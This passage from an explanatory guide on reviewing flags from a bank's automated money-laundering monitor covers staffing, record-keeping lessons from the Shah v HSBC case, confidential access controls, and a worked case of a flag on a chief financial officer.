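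A bank may still have good reasons to raise a threshold. JMLSG warns against overwhelming staff with false positives, but considers it inadequate to set alerts at whatever level existing staff can handle. The bank should therefore test what a higher threshold would miss and record why it is making the change.

Reading every flag in full takes 31 reviewers. If each costs $8,000 a month, the 11 extra reviewers cost $88,000 and find 28 more reportable payments than ranking does, which is about $3,100 per additional payment. The team would have only 30 spare hours, so if one reviewer is away for a month, 50 flags go unread.

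Splitting each review into two stages would probably save time. Suppose reviewers spend the first 30 minutes looking only for an obvious innocent explanation, such as a house sale. On the figures assumed earlier, they would close 1,107 flags at this stage, including 3 correct ones. The other 893 would each need the remaining 90 minutes.

hours needed = 2,000 × 0.5 + 893 × 1.5 ≈ 2,340

The existing team could then deal with every flag and have about 260 hours left. The plan works as long as the first check takes no more than about 44 minutes and is as accurate as assumed. To test its accuracy, the bank should fully review a sample of the flags closed at that stage.

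The team could use the spare hours to review 130 payments that scored just below the threshold. The FCA recommends looking for suspicious activity that a firm's existing monitoring misses. If 3% of these payments are reportable, reviewers should find about four, and finding 20 would mean the threshold is too high.

Flags about employees should stay out of the ranking. The monitor may have learned to score executives too low, so somebody should read these flags promptly whatever their score.

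### What to write down

Wigley made no note of why he reported Shah, although his superior thought he was keeping such notes. The main record from the time was the report itself. A clerk had drafted it, and Wigley later accepted that its wording was very poor. Before the trial HSBC listed nine reasons for his suspicion. Shah's barrister said that only three were in the report, and Wigley agreed that those three alone would probably not have made him suspicious.

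He gave evidence over six days, and HSBC's defence succeeded because Mr Justice Supperstone believed him. According to a summary on Mondaq, the judge remarked that a note made at the time would have been useful.

A good form might also have exposed a gap in what Wigley knew. Shah had said that he moved $28 million to HSBC because somebody was trying to get into his Swiss account. Wigley found this implausible. Shah's account manager had already checked the story with the Swiss bank, but Wigley didn't know that. He accepted at trial that speaking to her would have removed this reason for suspicion. Reviewers should therefore record on the form which innocent explanations they considered and who checked them.

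It should also identify which money the suspicion covers. Shah's barrister argued that one delayed payment, of $7,282.50, was to come from a separate deposit that Wigley had no reason to suspect. The judge thought the money was in the same account, but the parties were still arguing about it five years later.

The bank must decide whether reviewers see the monitor's recommendation before they form their own view. Showing it first saves time but makes independent judgement harder. Wigley said a colleague's suspicion should not influence him unless he knew the reasons for it, but he agreed that his colleagues' suspicions had influenced him. A sensible compromise is to show the facts in the flag immediately and hide the recommendation until the reviewer has written a sentence or two giving their own view.

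It is harder to decide whether to record decisions not to report. American banks don't have to record them, but for those that do, the October 2025 guidance from FinCEN and other agencies says a short statement will usually be enough, with more detail for complex cases. At three minutes each, notes on the 1,107 quickly closed flags would take about 55 hours a month. A careless note can also become evidence against the bank.

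The Shah trial supports keeping these notes only indirectly, because it concerned decisions to report. But an analyst who has to explain a closed flag years later will have the same trouble remembering. *Da Silva* provides another reason to keep them. In that case, the English Court of Appeal accepted that someone might suspect a crime, think again and honestly dismiss the idea. But a judge gives the jury a special direction about this only if there is some reason to suppose that the defendant went through such a thought process, and a dated note would provide that reason.

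ICAEW's *The nominated officer*, guidance from a British accountancy body, tells firms to have a procedure for recording the reasons for either decision. The bank in the worked case should write one line for each ordinary flag it closes, and a fuller note if an analyst has escalated the flag or it concerns an employee. The note may count against an analyst who missed something obvious, but the flag would already show what the analyst had read.

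For every flag, the bank should also save the model version, the input data, the threshold, the score and any written reason. This takes more storage than re-running the monitor later, but a retrained model may give a different score, and the supplier's vacant plot might have a building on it by then.

eCFR's *Suspicious Activity Report*, the rule for US national banks, requires a bank to keep each report and its supporting documentation for five years after filing. FFIEC defines that documentation as anything that helped the bank decide to report, which would normally include the flag. The rule does not cover closed flags, but keeping them for a similar period would have helped in a case like Shah's.

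### Who can query the monitor

If staff can question the monitor in ordinary language, the chief financial officer could ask whether it has flagged the supplier. Locking only that supplier's record would still reveal the flag, because a search for the supplier would return "access denied" while a search for any other would return "no flags". FFIEC treats even the fact that a bank has not filed a report as confidential. Staff outside the review team should therefore get the same reply whichever supplier they ask about.

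With wider access, a fraud investigator may recognise a supplier that the anti-money-laundering team does not know, and FFIEC wants those departments to share information. The bank could let reviewers open only the flags assigned to them, allow a few supervisors to search more widely, and log every search. If an employee repeatedly looks up one supplier, someone independent should check whether there is a good reason.

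FFIEC says that changes to the monitor's settings should generally need approval from the compliance officer or senior management. A chief financial officer is senior management, so the bank should leave these approvals to the compliance officer.

### The flag on the chief financial officer

Suppose the invented bank is a US national bank, and the monitor flags the officer's payments on Sunday 1 March 2026. The usual recipient reports to the officer, so the software sends the flag to the substitute, the head of internal audit, who reports to the board. She opens it on Monday.

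The monitor's written reason is "The chief financial officer probably controls a sham supplier." She keeps that text unaltered in a restricted file, because it is evidence. Her own record has a case number instead of a name, and more careful wording:

> Payments to one supplier appear to go to an account in the name of the employee who approved them. The supplier's address appears to be a vacant plot. Nobody has checked either claim yet.

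On the score alone, the officer is very probably innocent. If both facts are accurate, the chance of a sham rises to about even on the figures assumed earlier. She first looks for mistakes and innocent explanations, using records that she can consult without alerting anyone:

- She compares the full account number with the payroll record, in case the monitor matched only part of it.
- She checks property records and the company register, in case the supplier has moved.
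- She looks for a declared interest in the supplier that the board has approved. She requests the whole register of interests so that her request doesn't point to anyone.
- She reads the invoices and any contract, in case the finance department set up the "supplier" only to repay the officer's expenses.

Suppose such checks find an explanation for 70% of innocent officers and 5% of guilty ones, who may have prepared a cover story. Starting from an even chance:

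chance of guilt if she finds no explanation = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 76%

chance of guilt if she finds one = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.70) ≈ 7%

A 7% chance is close to where an ordinary flag starts, so she would confirm any explanation with a second record before closing the case.

In this case she finds none. The account numbers match in full, the plot has been empty for years, and nobody has declared an interest. The supplier charges $6,000 a month for consulting but has no contract. On Thursday 5 March she writes down that she suspects the payments are criminal, gives her reasons and decides that the bank must report them. The bank has until 4 April to file.

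The eCFR rule on insider crime applies if the bank has a "substantial basis" for identifying the insider. A score of 0.83 would not have met that standard, but the account records and the officer's approvals probably do. The report should set out those facts and leave the question of guilt open.

So far only the head of internal audit, one investigator and a lawyer know about the case. After filing, the bank should not put its notice to the other directors in any board papers that the officer receives.

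Refusing to pay the next invoice protects the bank's money but may alert the officer. The detective who investigated Shah testified that he had worried that delaying the $28 million transfer would "alert people". When the bank telephones law enforcement about the continuing crime, it can ask whether investigators would prefer that it pay. If an agency wants an account kept open, FFIEC advises the bank to get the request in writing, with its purpose and duration.

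The bank can report the officer on a suspicion, but it should have much better evidence and hear the officer's side before dismissing them. As Morrison Foerster notes, the American secrecy rule does not cover the underlying facts, so an interviewer could ask the officer about the invoices and the account without mentioning a report.

A British bank should speak to the authorities before any interview. Supperstone held that a bank must refuse a customer's request for information if answering it would risk tipping off. He added that a customer's innocence would not remove the risk, because the investigation might extend to other people.

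The officer may also ask for a copy of their personal data. According to A&O Shearman's *UK JMLSG final amendments to Part 1 of AML/CFT guidance* (2026), the British industry guidance revised in February covers such requests when a firm has made a report. Treasury approval was still pending at the end of March, according to Ropes & Gray's *Revisions to JMLSG Guidance* (2026).

If investigators clear the officer, the bank should correct the file and tell everyone who knew about the suspicion. It should also make sure the monitor's training data doesn't record the case as a correct flag.

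### How the procedure can fail

Reviewers may start to approve or close flags without thinking about them. If the bank assigns flags at random, a reviewer who reads 65 a month should find about five that are right. The chance that none of them is right is small:

0.92^65 ≈ 0.4%

A supervisor should check the work of a reviewer who closes every flag for a month, though this can happen by chance. To find reviewers who accept whatever an AI agent recommends, the bank can put a false address in some test memos and see who notices. It can also check review times. If the 700-flag backlog disappears without new staff or a quicker first check, the average review must have fallen from two hours to 78 minutes.

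High volumes alone do not prove that reviews are careless. Wigley's office had a team of four and received about 10,000 internal reports a year, or roughly 40 per working day, so nobody could have spent two hours on each. But the office passed on only about 4,500 of them, and Wigley dealt personally with the few consent requests from the private bank.

Staffing may also start to determine the thresholds. The clearest sign is a flag count that stays close to 1,300 a month while the number of payments rises by a fifth. Other signs are memos that cite the team's size to justify a higher threshold and, as at U.S. Bank, a decision to stop the below-threshold tests.

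Summaries can overstate what the monitor found. The monitor may find that one database lists the supplier's address as vacant. An analyst then writes that the address is vacant, and a paper for the board calls the supplier fake. Each version drops a qualification, though nobody has lied. The bank can catch this by tracing every claim in a sample of case files back to a record. Overstatement is unfair to the officer and dangerous for the bank, because a file labelled "confirmed laundering" will be very hard to explain if the bank decided not to report.
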